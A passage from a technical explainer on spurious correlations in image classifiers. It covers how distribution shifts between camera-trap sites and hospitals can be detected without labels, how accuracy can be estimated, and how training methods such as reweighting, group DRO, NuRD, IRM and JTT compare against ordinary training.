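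SpuriVerse also covers much more than backgrounds. In 37% of its cases, the most prominent object distracted the model from the one in the question, and in another 33%, the misleading clue was an object that often accompanies the wrong answer. The benchmark shows that familiar associations could still mislead models from 2024 and 2025, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in everyday images. All 15 models are now well behind the strongest available, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

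Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only 2 points. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for some of the correlations raised its accuracy on original images for other correlations from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on shortcuts for some of its accuracy on ordinary questions. It may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because that answer was wrong throughout the fine-tuning data.

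## How can a shift be detected before labels are available?

An ecologist who sets up a new camera, or a hospital that installs a classifier, soon has many images but no labels. From the images alone, they can ask whether the data differ from the training data and whether the classifier has become less accurate. A change in the data does not always reduce accuracy. For example, a new scanner may add a border that the classifier ignores. Accuracy can also fall while the images stay the same. Suppose every photograph at sites A and B were too blurred to show the species. No method could tell the two sets of images apart, but a classifier that guessed the animal from the ground would be right 90% of the time at site A and 10% at site B.

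### Telling datasets apart

One way to detect a shift is to train a classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. If two datasets come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance on new images. Torralba and Efros called this test "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, and it named the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Some datasets had more city scenes and others more countryside, which explains part of the result. But a classifier given only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset had more side views, for example, and another had more racing cars.

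Classifiers also transferred poorly between these datasets. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find images containing a car and scored them by average precision, which is higher when images with cars are ranked above images without them. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger collections: YFCC, from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from across the web. After training on a million images from each, a network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection, and the network's accuracy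 on new images was no better than chance.

It is less clear what the network had learned. When Liu and He blurred the images, added noise or lowered the resolution, networks trained on the altered images still scored between 68% and 81%. Liu and He concluded that the networks used more than subtle traces of how the files had been processed. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. Typical image sizes differ between the collections, and shrinking every image to the same size leaves traces that depend on each image's original size. To test whether networks use these traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. When the images were resized in two steps, which weakens the traces, accuracy fell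 from 84–87% to 68–72%.

They also trained networks only on what resizing removes, by shrinking each image, enlarging it again, and subtracting the result from the original. These networks scored 88% to 89%. The experiments show that networks can exploit traces of resizing, but not that they rely on those traces alone. Resizing in two steps also destroys real detail, and the images left after subtraction still contain outlines and fine textures of the objects.

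Saleknia and Sabokrou instead sorted the images into three clusters by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Even with the best matching of clusters to collections, only 47% of images were in the right cluster. They concluded that the collections differ much less in content than the 84.7% suggests.

However, clustering can miss a change in pairing. Sorting the pooled photographs from sites A and B into two clusters would probably separate grass from snow, or deer from foxes. Each cluster would contain the same number of images from each site, so knowing an image's cluster would predict its site no better than chance. A classifier trained to predict the site could do better by learning which combinations of animal and ground are typical of each site.

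### Testing patches of background

Before any target images arrive, developers can check whether the background predicts the label in the source data. They cut a small patch from a part of each image that does not show the object, then try to predict the label from the patch. Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, trained one network on full images and another on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the top left corner. The table shows four of the six datasets.

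| Dataset | Full images | Corner patches | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-20, objects on a turntable | 100% | 27.8% | 5% |
| CT scans of lungs | 70% | 44% | 25% |
| Natural images | 85% | 27.6% | 14.3% |
| Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet | 59% | 17% | 10% |

The patches look much alike to a person, but Erukude suggests that small differences in lighting or camera temperature could leave traces that a network can use.

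This test shows whether the background contains a clue, but not whether a network trained on full images uses it. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network on full images from eight plant and farm datasets, then tested them on patches from the corners and the centre. The networks beat random guessing on six datasets, four of them by a wide margin. Part of this advantage came from unequal label frequencies. If one disease makes up 60% of a dataset with five labels, a network that always names it scores 60%, while random guessing scores 20%. When Dalal and colleagues balanced the labels in the four datasets with the clearest results, some networks lost much of their advantage, but others still beat guessing.

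A low score on patches is weak evidence that a network ignores the background, because a tiny patch enlarged to fill the whole input looks unlike anything in the training data. For images with no empty corner, *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) proposes filtering the whole image, because mathematical filters affect meaningful context and systematic background traces differently. Erukude also tried cutting images into tiles and shuffling them. A network still scored 40% on the natural images when every pixel was shuffled separately. But shuffling preserves the object's colours, so this score does not show that the network used the background.

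At site A, a corner patch would show grass or snow, and developers could use it to predict the animal correctly 90% of the time. They would learn from this that the background is linked to the animal, but not that the link reverses at site B.

### Comparing the classifier's outputs

Once target images are available, developers can run a two-sample test, which calculates how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on raw images because each image contains thousands of numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers first. One option is to use the probabilities that an existing classifier gives to each label. For each label, they compared the source and target probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest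 gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$Z = \sup_v |F_{\text{source}}(v) - F_{\text{target}}(v)|$$

With $K$ labels there are $K$ tests, so they reported a shift only if the smallest p-value was below $0.05/K$. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% or less.

Rabanser and colleagues altered the test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), for example by adding noise, rotating and enlarging images, or removing images of one class. The table shows how often each method detected the change.

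| What the test compares | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, each tested separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Accuracy of a network trained to tell source from target | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The test on probabilities worked best at every sample size, and the test on predicted labels was much less sensitive. Detection also depended on the type of change. With 100 target images, the test on probabilities detected 70% of the largest rotations, translations and enlargements, but only 7% of cases where images of one class were missing.

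None of these alterations deliberately changed which backgrounds appeared with which labels. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can leave the reduced numbers unchanged, but they suspect this is very rare unless someone causes it on purpose. The two-site example is an exception for tests on predicted labels, since it can arise without an attacker.

A detected shift may also be harmless. In one experiment, the source images showed household objects from one side and the target images from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. The test also detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test images, partly because the sixes looked slightly different, and this shift also did little harm.

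### What the tests would show at site B

The best classifier for site A, derived earlier, combines the animal's features, which indicate the correct label in 80% of images, with the ground, which does so in 90%. It always predicts deer on grass and fox on snow. Both sites have 500 images on grass and 500 on snow, so it predicts 500 deer and 500 foxes at each site, and a test comparing these predicted labels would show no shift.

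Its confidence does change. When the two clues agree, the odds multiply to $4 \times 9 = 36$ to 1, so the classifier's confidence is 36/37, or 97%. When they conflict, its confidence is 9/13, or 69%, as calculated earlier. The clues agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $72\% + 2\% = 74\%$ of images at site A and $8\% + 18\% = 26\%$ at site B. The mean confidence is therefore

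$$\text{Site A: } 0.74 \times \tfrac{36}{37} + 0.26 \times \tfrac{9}{13} = 0.90$$

$$\text{Site B: } 0.26 \times \tfrac{36}{37} + 0.74 \times \tfrac{9}{13} \approx 0.77$$

| | Confidence | Share of site A | Accuracy at site A | Share of site B | Accuracy at site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues agree | 97% | 74% | 97% | 26% | 31% |
| Clues conflict | 69% | 26% | 69% | 74% | 3% |
| All images | 90% at A, 77% at B | 100% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

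A test on the probabilities would easily detect this shift. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.24, and with 1,000 images from each site, a gap of 0.07 is significant. But the fall in confidence greatly understates the fall in accuracy, since confidence falls by 13 points and accuracy by 80. With only two labels, confidence in the chosen one can't be below 50%, so mean confidence can't indicate an accuracy of 10%.

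The outputs of a classifier that used only the ground would not reveal the shift. The classifier would be 90% confident about every image at both sites, and the distribution of its probabilities would not change.

To test the pairing directly, developers need separate estimates of the animal and the ground, for example from two classifiers trained for those tasks. Each estimate is split evenly at both sites, so the shift is visible only when the two are combined. The share of images in which the animal appears on its typical ground falls from 74% to 26%.

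This share can even reveal the accuracy of the original classifier. If the animal reading is right 80% of the time on either ground, then at match rate $m$ the two readings agree in a share

$$0.8m + 0.2(1-m) = 0.2 + 0.6m$$

of images. An agreement of 26% gives $m = 10\%$, which is also the classifier's accuracy at site B.

The calculation depends on the animal reading remaining 80% accurate at the new site. If it were only 20% accurate there, a match rate of 90% would also produce 26% agreement, and the original classifier would still be 90% accurate. The unlabelled readings would be the same in both cases, but a weaker assumption rules out the second. If the animal reading is at least 50% accurate, and equally accurate on typical and unusual ground, the classifier's accuracy must be between 0% and 26%.

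### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Every method of estimating accuracy without target labels depends on assumptions about the shift. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target images is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target, unless assumptions about the shift leave only one possible $p(y|x)$ there. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

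In one example, two classes have overlapping images, and images typical of one class are more common in the target data. Under label shift, an ambiguous image is now more likely to belong to that class, while under covariate shift that probability has not changed. The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, but the classifier's error rate differs.

Many practical methods assume that a classifier's confidence remains informative. The simplest uses the mean confidence on target images as the estimate of accuracy. Another starts with the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence. Both would estimate 77% at site B. Garg and colleagues propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC):

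1. Choose a threshold so that the share of source images with confidence above it equals the source accuracy.
2. Use the share of target images above the same threshold as the estimate of target accuracy.

At site A, 90% of images must count as above the threshold. These are the 74% in which the clues agree, plus 16 percentage points from the 26% in which they conflict. If the method chooses at random among images with equal confidence, it estimates accuracy at site B as $26\% + 74\% \times 16/26$, or about 72%, which is 62 points too high.

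ATC did much better in Garg and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, after the researchers adjusted the classifiers' confidence to match accuracy on source data.

| Shift | Mean confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, with new subtypes in each class | 26.1 | 11.4 |
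| Non-living things, with new subtypes in each class | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last two rows are the more worrying ones for a new site, where familiar labels may cover animals or objects that look unfamiliar.

Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in an artificial case where only the strength of a spurious correlation changes. There, the true feature always identifies the label, and errors and below-threshold confidence occur only on images whose spurious feature is misleading. As these images become more common, the error rate and the share of images below the threshold therefore grow in proportion. The two-site example differs because the animal's features are unreliable. The classifier is right about most of its low-confidence images at site A but wrong about nearly all of them at site B.

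Other signals have similar weaknesses. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly the target images would change the classifier's last layer in one training step. The method uses the classifier's own predictions as labels when its confidence is high and random labels when it is low, which assumes that most errors have low confidence. But at site B, the classifier is wrong with 97% confidence on 18% of all images. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares 12 signals on four groups of image datasets. Dispersity describes how predictions are spread across the labels, which is the same at sites A and B. The comparison also assumes that the target contains no new classes, but a new camera may photograph new species.

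### A test with an error guarantee

Often a user only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen too far. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, designed a test for a drop larger than a margin $m$ that the user chooses:

1. Use labelled source images to train a small model that predicts, from signals such as confidence, the probability that the classifier is right about an image.
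2. Average this probability over a separate set of source images and over the user's unlabelled images, giving $\mu_{\text{source}}$ and $\mu_{\text{target}}$.
3. Start from the hypothesis that $\mu_{\text{target}} < \mu_{\text{source}} - m$. Return "suitable" if the data reject it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Too few images therefore lead to a result of "inconclusive" rather than "suitable". If accuracy has fallen by more than $m$, the probability of returning "suitable" is guaranteed to be at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

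The guarantee requires independent, normally distributed samples. It also requires the average predicted probability to match the true accuracy at both source and target, or the size of any mismatch to be known and small. If $\Delta$ is the average predicted probability minus the true accuracy, the corrected margin is

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}.$$

Measuring $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ requires labelled target images. Pouget and colleagues recommend periodically collecting a small set and say there is no guarantee without this calibration.

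At site B, the average predicted probability would be about 77% and the true accuracy 10%, so $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is about 0.67. With 1,000 images from each site, a user who accepts a loss of 15 points would probably get the answer "suitable", although the real loss is 80 points. With a margin of 5 points, the answer would almost certainly be "inconclusive". A mismatch this large is outside the conditions of the guarantee, but the correction would still help by changing the 15-point margin to about −52 points, which no classifier that starts at 90% could satisfy.

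The filter worked well on real satellite images, even without the correction. Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments with a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the user's images than on the test images. The experiments reused 46 sets of user images and three trained models, so they were not independent. The method is designed only for covariate shift, and because it tests average accuracy, it could approve a classifier that fails on a small group.

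### Labelling a small sample

The most direct check is to label some target images. If a developer draws $n$ images at random and the classifier labels a share $\hat{a}$ of them correctly, an approximate 95% interval for its accuracy is

$$\hat{a} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n}}.$$

With 100 labeled images from site B, the classifier from site A would typically get 10 right, an accuracy of 10% with a margin of error of about 6 points. The margin is also about 6 points at 90% accuracy, and it peaks at about 10 points at 50%. A hundred labels are therefore more than enough to show that the classifier fails at site B, but too few to reliably distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%. Reducing the margin to 2 points at 90% accuracy would take about 860 labels.

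Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that a network most confidently assigns to the target rather than the source. This can expose a harmful shift with fewer labels, but it does not estimate average accuracy. At site B, such a network would tend to select images in which the clues conflict, and the classifier labels only 3% of those correctly.

A random sample can also be too small to measure accuracy on rare groups. Among 100 images from site B, only about five would show deer on grass. Near-duplicates further reduce the information in a sample, since a camera trap may take several pictures during one visit by an animal. If 100 pictures came from ten visits, and the classifier got each visit entirely right or entirely wrong, they would be only as informative as ten independent images. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error would then be about 19 percentage points instead of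 6.

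## Can training methods remove the reliance on the background?

Simple changes to training can remove much of a classifier's reliance on the background if developers know the background of every training image and each label sometimes appears on each background. Some methods require only the site each image came from, and others require neither the site nor the background, but results are less dependable with less information. No method has consistently beaten ordinary training (ERM) at new sites.

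### Balancing the groups

Developers can remove the link between animal and ground at site A without taking new photographs by giving each training image the weight

$$w(y, z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y|z)}.$$

An image of a deer on grass gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, and one of a deer on snow gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The 450 deer on grass then count as 250 images, and so do the 50 deer on snow. The weights balance the foxes in the same way, so the ground no longer predicts the animal. The best classifier for the weighted data uses the animal's features and scores 80% at both sites. At site A, this is 10 points lower than the score of the best classifier for the unweighted data, which was 90%. These weights require only site A's data, unlike the earlier weights, which made site A's data match site B's.

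Weighting adds no new pictures of deer on snow. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

An average over the 1,000 weighted images is about as noisy as an average over 360 equally weighted ones. With a match rate of 99% instead of 90%, the effective sample size would be only about 40.

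Group-balanced subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. At site A, this leaves 50 images per group, or 200 in total. Although 200 is fewer than 360, Puli and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that subsampling produces more robust models than reweighting. Memorization may explain why. In the full data from site A, a model that follows the ground has fewer images left to memorize than one that follows the animal, and reweighting does not change that. After subsampling, a model that follows the ground has 100 images left to memorize, while one that follows the animal has only 40.

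Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

In practice, training gradually increases the weight of groups with high loss. At site A, a classifier that relies on the ground gets every deer on snow wrong, so that group would gain weight until the classifier changed. However, a large network can fit every training image, leaving almost no loss in any group for the reweighting to correct. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the method for neural networks, therefore stressed that it needs strong regularization, such as a penalty on large network weights.

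Last-layer retraining takes less computation. Developers train a network in the ordinary way, freeze all but the last layer, and refit that layer on a small set with the same number of images from each group. This works if the network has learned to recognise the animal but its last layer gives the background too much weight. The frozen layers still encode the background, and *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy alone does not show that a network's features have become independent of it.

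None of these methods can balance a group that has no images. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained CLIP on two versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 73% when 5% of the birds were on the unusual background and 24% when none were. They did not test last-layer retraining on the second version because earlier work had shown that it fails there. Their own method, which pretrains on birds pasted onto many random backgrounds, reached 92%.

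### Nuisance-Randomized Distillation

Balancing groups also requires a small number of distinct backgrounds. If $z$ is the strip of pixels around the edge of a photograph, almost every image has its own value of $z$, so most groups contain a single image. Puli and colleagues developed Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD) for such cases. It uses $z$ only during training.

The method assumes the kind of family described earlier, in which datasets differ only in $p(z|y)$. To show what can go wrong within such a family, Puli and colleagues use a simple example in which the label is a number and the "image" consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

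$$y \sim N(0, 1), \quad z \sim N(ay, 0.5), \quad x_1 \sim N(y - z, 1.5), \quad x_2 \sim N(y + z, 0.5)$$

Here $N(m, v)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and $a$ sets the link between the nuisance and the label. In the source, $a = 1$, so $z$ is usually close to $y$ and $x_2$ is close to $2y$. The best model for the source therefore relies mainly on $x_2$. In the target, $a = -1$, so $z$ tends to cancel $y$, and $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label.

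The source model's predicted mean squared error is about 0.18, but its actual error in the target is about 0.78. Guessing zero for every image gives an error of 1, so the model's guesses are still slightly closer on average. However, they are far too confident. Puli and colleagues measure performance by the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the true label, which heavily penalizes confident errors. They prove that the source model does worse by this measure than a model that doesn't use the image.

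Balancing the data so that $y$ and $z$ are independent would be enough if each feature depended on only the label or only the nuisance. Here both features depend on both, just as the average brightness of a photograph depends on the animal's coat and the ground. A model trained on balanced data uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ but gives more weight to $x_2$ because it is less noisy, so its predictions still depend on $z$. If $z$ is strongly linked to $y$ in another dataset, the model can again do worse than one that ignores the image. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ avoids this problem because $z$ cancels, leaving $2y$ plus noise.

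Puli and colleagues call a representation $r(x)$, meaning a summary of the image, uncorrelating if $z$ gives no further information about the label once $r(x)$ is known, in the balanced data. For such a representation, the prediction has the same form whatever the value of $z$:

$$p_{\text{balanced}}(y | r) = \frac{p(y)\, p(r | y, z)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, p(r | y', z)}$$

For continuous labels, as in the example, an integral replaces the sum. Every term on the right-hand side is the same throughout the family, so the formula still holds when the link between label and background changes. Puli and colleagues prove that the resulting model does at least as well on every dataset in the family as a model that ignores the image. They also prove that, among uncorrelating representations, the one with the most information about the label, measured on balanced data, is the best for every dataset in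 the family.

NuRD looks for that representation in two steps:

1. Train a model to predict the label from $z$ alone, and use its estimate of $p(y|z)$ to weight the images as above. Another version generates new balanced images instead.
2. On the balanced data, train a representation $r$ and a classifier to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y | r(x))\right] - \lambda\, I\big([y, r(x)];\, z\big).$$

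The first term rewards correct predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $I$ is mutual information, which is zero only if $z$ is independent of the label and representation taken together. A separate network estimates $I$ during training.

In a test with coloured digits that closely resembles the two-site example, colour predicted the label 90% of the time in the source and 10% in the target, while the digit predicted it 75% of the time in both. ERM's accuracy on the target was 10%. NuRD with reweighting reached 75%, the highest accuracy possible without using colour.

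The researchers also built a harder test from two chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the target reversed these shares. Each image was only 32 by 32 pixels, and $z$ was a 4-pixel border containing no lung. They also used the border of each photograph as $z$ in their version of Waterbirds.

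| | Held-out source images | Reversed target |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ERM | 89% | 37% |
| Chest X-rays, NuRD with reweighting | 75% | 61% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 91% | 66% |
| Waterbirds, NuRD with reweighting | 85% | 83% |

On Waterbirds, NuRD came close to the 90% accuracy that a network reached after training on data with no link between bird and background. On the X-rays, it did much better than ERM but only 11 points better than guessing, and the version that generates images scored just 41%. Using the image border can correct for the scanner only to the extent that the scanner leaves traces in the border. The low resolution may also have hidden signs of pneumonia.

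### When only the site is known

Developers often know which camera or hospital produced an image but not which of its features are misleading. If they have data from several sites, they can look for features whose relationship with the label stays the same. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features $\phi(x)$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best choice at every training site:

$$\min_{\phi, w} \sum_s R_s(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } R_s(w' \circ \phi) \text{ over } w' \text{ at every site } s$$

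$R_s$ is the average loss at site $s$. Suppose developers train on site A and on another site with a match rate of 70%. A fox-like animal on grass is a deer with probability 69% at site A but 37% at the other site, so no classifier that uses both the animal's appearance and the ground can be optimal at both sites. If $\phi$ discards the ground, a fox-like animal is a fox with probability 80% at both sites, so one classifier suits both.

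This works only if the match rate differs between the sites. If it were 90% at both, the link with the ground would look invariant and IRM would not discard it. Differences in label frequency would make IRM treat even the animal's own features as unstable. A fox-like animal would be a deer with probability 20% where the species are equally common, but 69% at a site where 90% of the animals were deer.

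A flexible network can also satisfy the condition without learning anything stable. If it memorizes every training image, its loss is close to zero at every site, so its classifier is optimal at each. Puli and colleagues describe a related failure in which the environments have no images in common, so the network can tell them apart and learn a separate rule for each. Camera traps are vulnerable to this because every camera has its own scene.

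Feature alignment adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when features have different distributions at different sites:

$$\min_{\phi, w} \sum_s R_s(w \circ \phi) + \lambda \sum_{s < s'} D\big(p_s(\phi(x)),\, p_{s'}(\phi(x))\big)$$

Methods differ in how they measure the distance $D$. CORAL compares the means and covariances of the features. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains a second network to predict the site from the features, while adjusting the features so that this network fails.

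Alignment can greatly reduce accuracy when label frequencies differ between sites. If deer make up 90% of the animals at one site and 10% at another, a feature that identifies deer perfectly must have different distributions at the two sites. A classifier using perfectly aligned features would predict "deer" equally often at both, so its average accuracy over the two sites could not exceed 60%. Kalluri and colleagues suspected this kind of problem when adaptation methods failed on photographs from the United States and Asia.

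Alignment can also miss a link between label and background that differs between sites. Site A and the site with a 70% match rate each have half their images on grass, so a feature that records only the ground is already aligned. Class-conditional methods compare features separately for each label. They would penalize this feature because 90% of the deer at site A stand on grass, compared with 70% at the other site. They still cannot detect a link that is equally strong at every training site.

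### Inferring the groups from errors

With neither background nor site labels, developers can use a first model's mistakes to guess which images are exceptions. Just Train Twice (JTT) works as follows:

1. Train a first, deliberately limited model with ERM.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model with extra weight on those images.

If the first model at site A classifies animals by the ground, it misclassifies the 50 deer on snow and the 50 foxes on grass. Counting each of these images nine times would balance the four groups exactly. But if the first model memorizes all its training images, it misclassifies none of them, which leaves no images to count more than once.

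Mislabelled images are another difficulty. Suppose 5% of the labels at site A are wrong. A model that follows the ground would then appear to misclassify 140 images, of which 45 are ordinary images with wrong labels. JTT would give extra weight to those 45 too. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, a method meant to reduce such noise. CHORD uses several pretrained networks to find images that might be exceptions in their class. It then suppresses the suspected bias in the original model's features, keeps the candidates that move back towards their own class, and retrains the last layer with extra weight on them. The table gives the Waterbirds accuracies listed in the paper. AFR also retrains the last layer, giving more weight to images with a high loss.

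| Method | Use of group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| JTT | Validation | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| AFR | Validation | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| CHORD | None | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 94.2% | 92.9% |

Although CHORD appears to need no group information, it used the validation images to find its candidates and retrain the last layer. The standard Waterbirds validation set lacks the misleading link between label and background, and a developer with data only from site A would have no such set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) similarly reports that every method in its own comparison used group information to select the final model, including those designed to work without it.

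Li and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on a CheXpert task was 31.2% with ERM, 71.4% with CHORD and 74.5% with group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 89.8% with ERM to 81.6% with CHORD and 78.9% with group DRO. A hospital whose patients resembled the training data might reasonably prefer ERM, unless errors on the rare groups were especially harmful.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods in a less favourable setting, with few images and a very strong spurious correlation in both the training and validation data. The validation sets contained too few images that broke the correlation for reliable tuning. If a group has only five validation images, for example, one error changes its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Automated tools for finding the groups also worked poorly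 when the groups were very unequal in size. The most consistent method they tested adds edited versions of the training images rather than just reweighting the existing ones.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Developers of a new method usually compare it with ERM themselves, and can easily spend more effort tuning their own method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a benchmark called DomainBed to make the comparison fairer. It initially covered nine algorithms and seven datasets, including Beery and colleagues' camera traps. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, such as a camera location or a style of picture, and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every algorithm in each test and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

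Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best results on these datasets. For PACS, which contains four styles of picture, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists DomainBed figures of 85.5% for ERM, 86.2% for CORAL, 84.4% for group DRO, 83.7% for DANN and 83.5% for IRM. Here group DRO treated each domain as a group, which is a weaker use of the method than treating each combination of label and background as a group.

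DomainBed is better evidence about changes of style or place than about reversed correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that relying on spurious features can still improve accuracy on many of its datasets, so a method that removed this reliance might score no better. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to build a test in which the reliance does not help. It shows four breeds of dog on six kinds of background, and the target pairs breeds with backgrounds in combinations that never occur in training. Averaged over six versions of the task, a small network scored 63.1% with ERM, 63.5% with group DRO, 60.6% with IRM and 70.8% with CORAL. The best method, another form of alignment, reached 71.9%. Every breed is equally common in the training data, so alignment avoids the problem with label frequencies that real sites often have.

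Results on data from real hospitals were less encouraging. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American collections and tested them on PadChest, one from outside the United States. They chose settings using only data from the training hospitals. In a harder version, they resampled the data so that pneumonia was much more common among men than women in the training data, but equally common in both sexes in the test data.

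| Training method | AUC for pneumonia, original data | AUC for pneumonia, with the link to sex |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.718 | 0.640 |
| Group DRO | 0.725 | 0.648 |
| IRM | 0.711 | 0.605 |
| CORAL | 0.756 | 0.653 |
| ERM trained on PadChest itself | 0.841 | 0.840 |

CORAL did best of the four methods trained without PadChest data, but it did slightly worse than ERM when the networks predicted eight conditions at once. When the link was to sex, none of the methods came close to the network trained on PadChest, although that network could use any correlations particular to PadChest. In experiments on intensive-care records rather than images, Zhang and colleagues found clear gains over ERM only when spurious correlations were extreme. Even then, the methods did much worse than a model trained without the misleading feature.

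Methods that are given the misleading attribute can do much better. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ERM with rebalancing and several ways of separating the disease from the nuisance. Their tasks included detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, where they linked the disease to the patient's sex, and detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, where they linked it to an artificial filter. In both, 95% of training images followed the link and 95% of target images reversed it.

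The rebalancing method repeated images from the rare groups. Adversarial training worked like DANN, but was designed to remove information about the nuisance from the features rather than information about the site. The other methods divided the network's features into a part for the disease and a part for the nuisance, and penalized statistical dependence between the two. The table also shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the nuisance from the features meant for the disease. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

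| Method | Lungs: AUC | Lungs: sex identified | Eyes: AUC | Eyes: filter identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| The same penalty with rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

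On the chest X-ray task, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement, though the features still revealed the patient's sex. Rebalancing also raised the AUC on the ordinary CheXpert test images from 0.79 to 0.88, so on this task the model became more robust without losing accuracy.

The distance-correlation penalty hardly helped on the lung data until the researchers balanced it. In unbalanced data, disease and sex are correlated, so even features that captured each perfectly would be dependent, and the penalty would discourage them. NuRD avoids this conflict by balancing the data first. But the conflict doesn't fully explain the result, because the mutual-information penalty worked well without balancing.

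### Backgrounds absent from training

Müller and Berens's target images contain only combinations of disease and nuisance that also occur in training. The same is true of Waterbirds, which Lynch and colleagues classify as having no unseen test domain. Its test images show new birds and scenes but the same kinds of background. A method can therefore score over 90% on the worst group by learning to ignore the difference between these particular kinds of land and water scenes.

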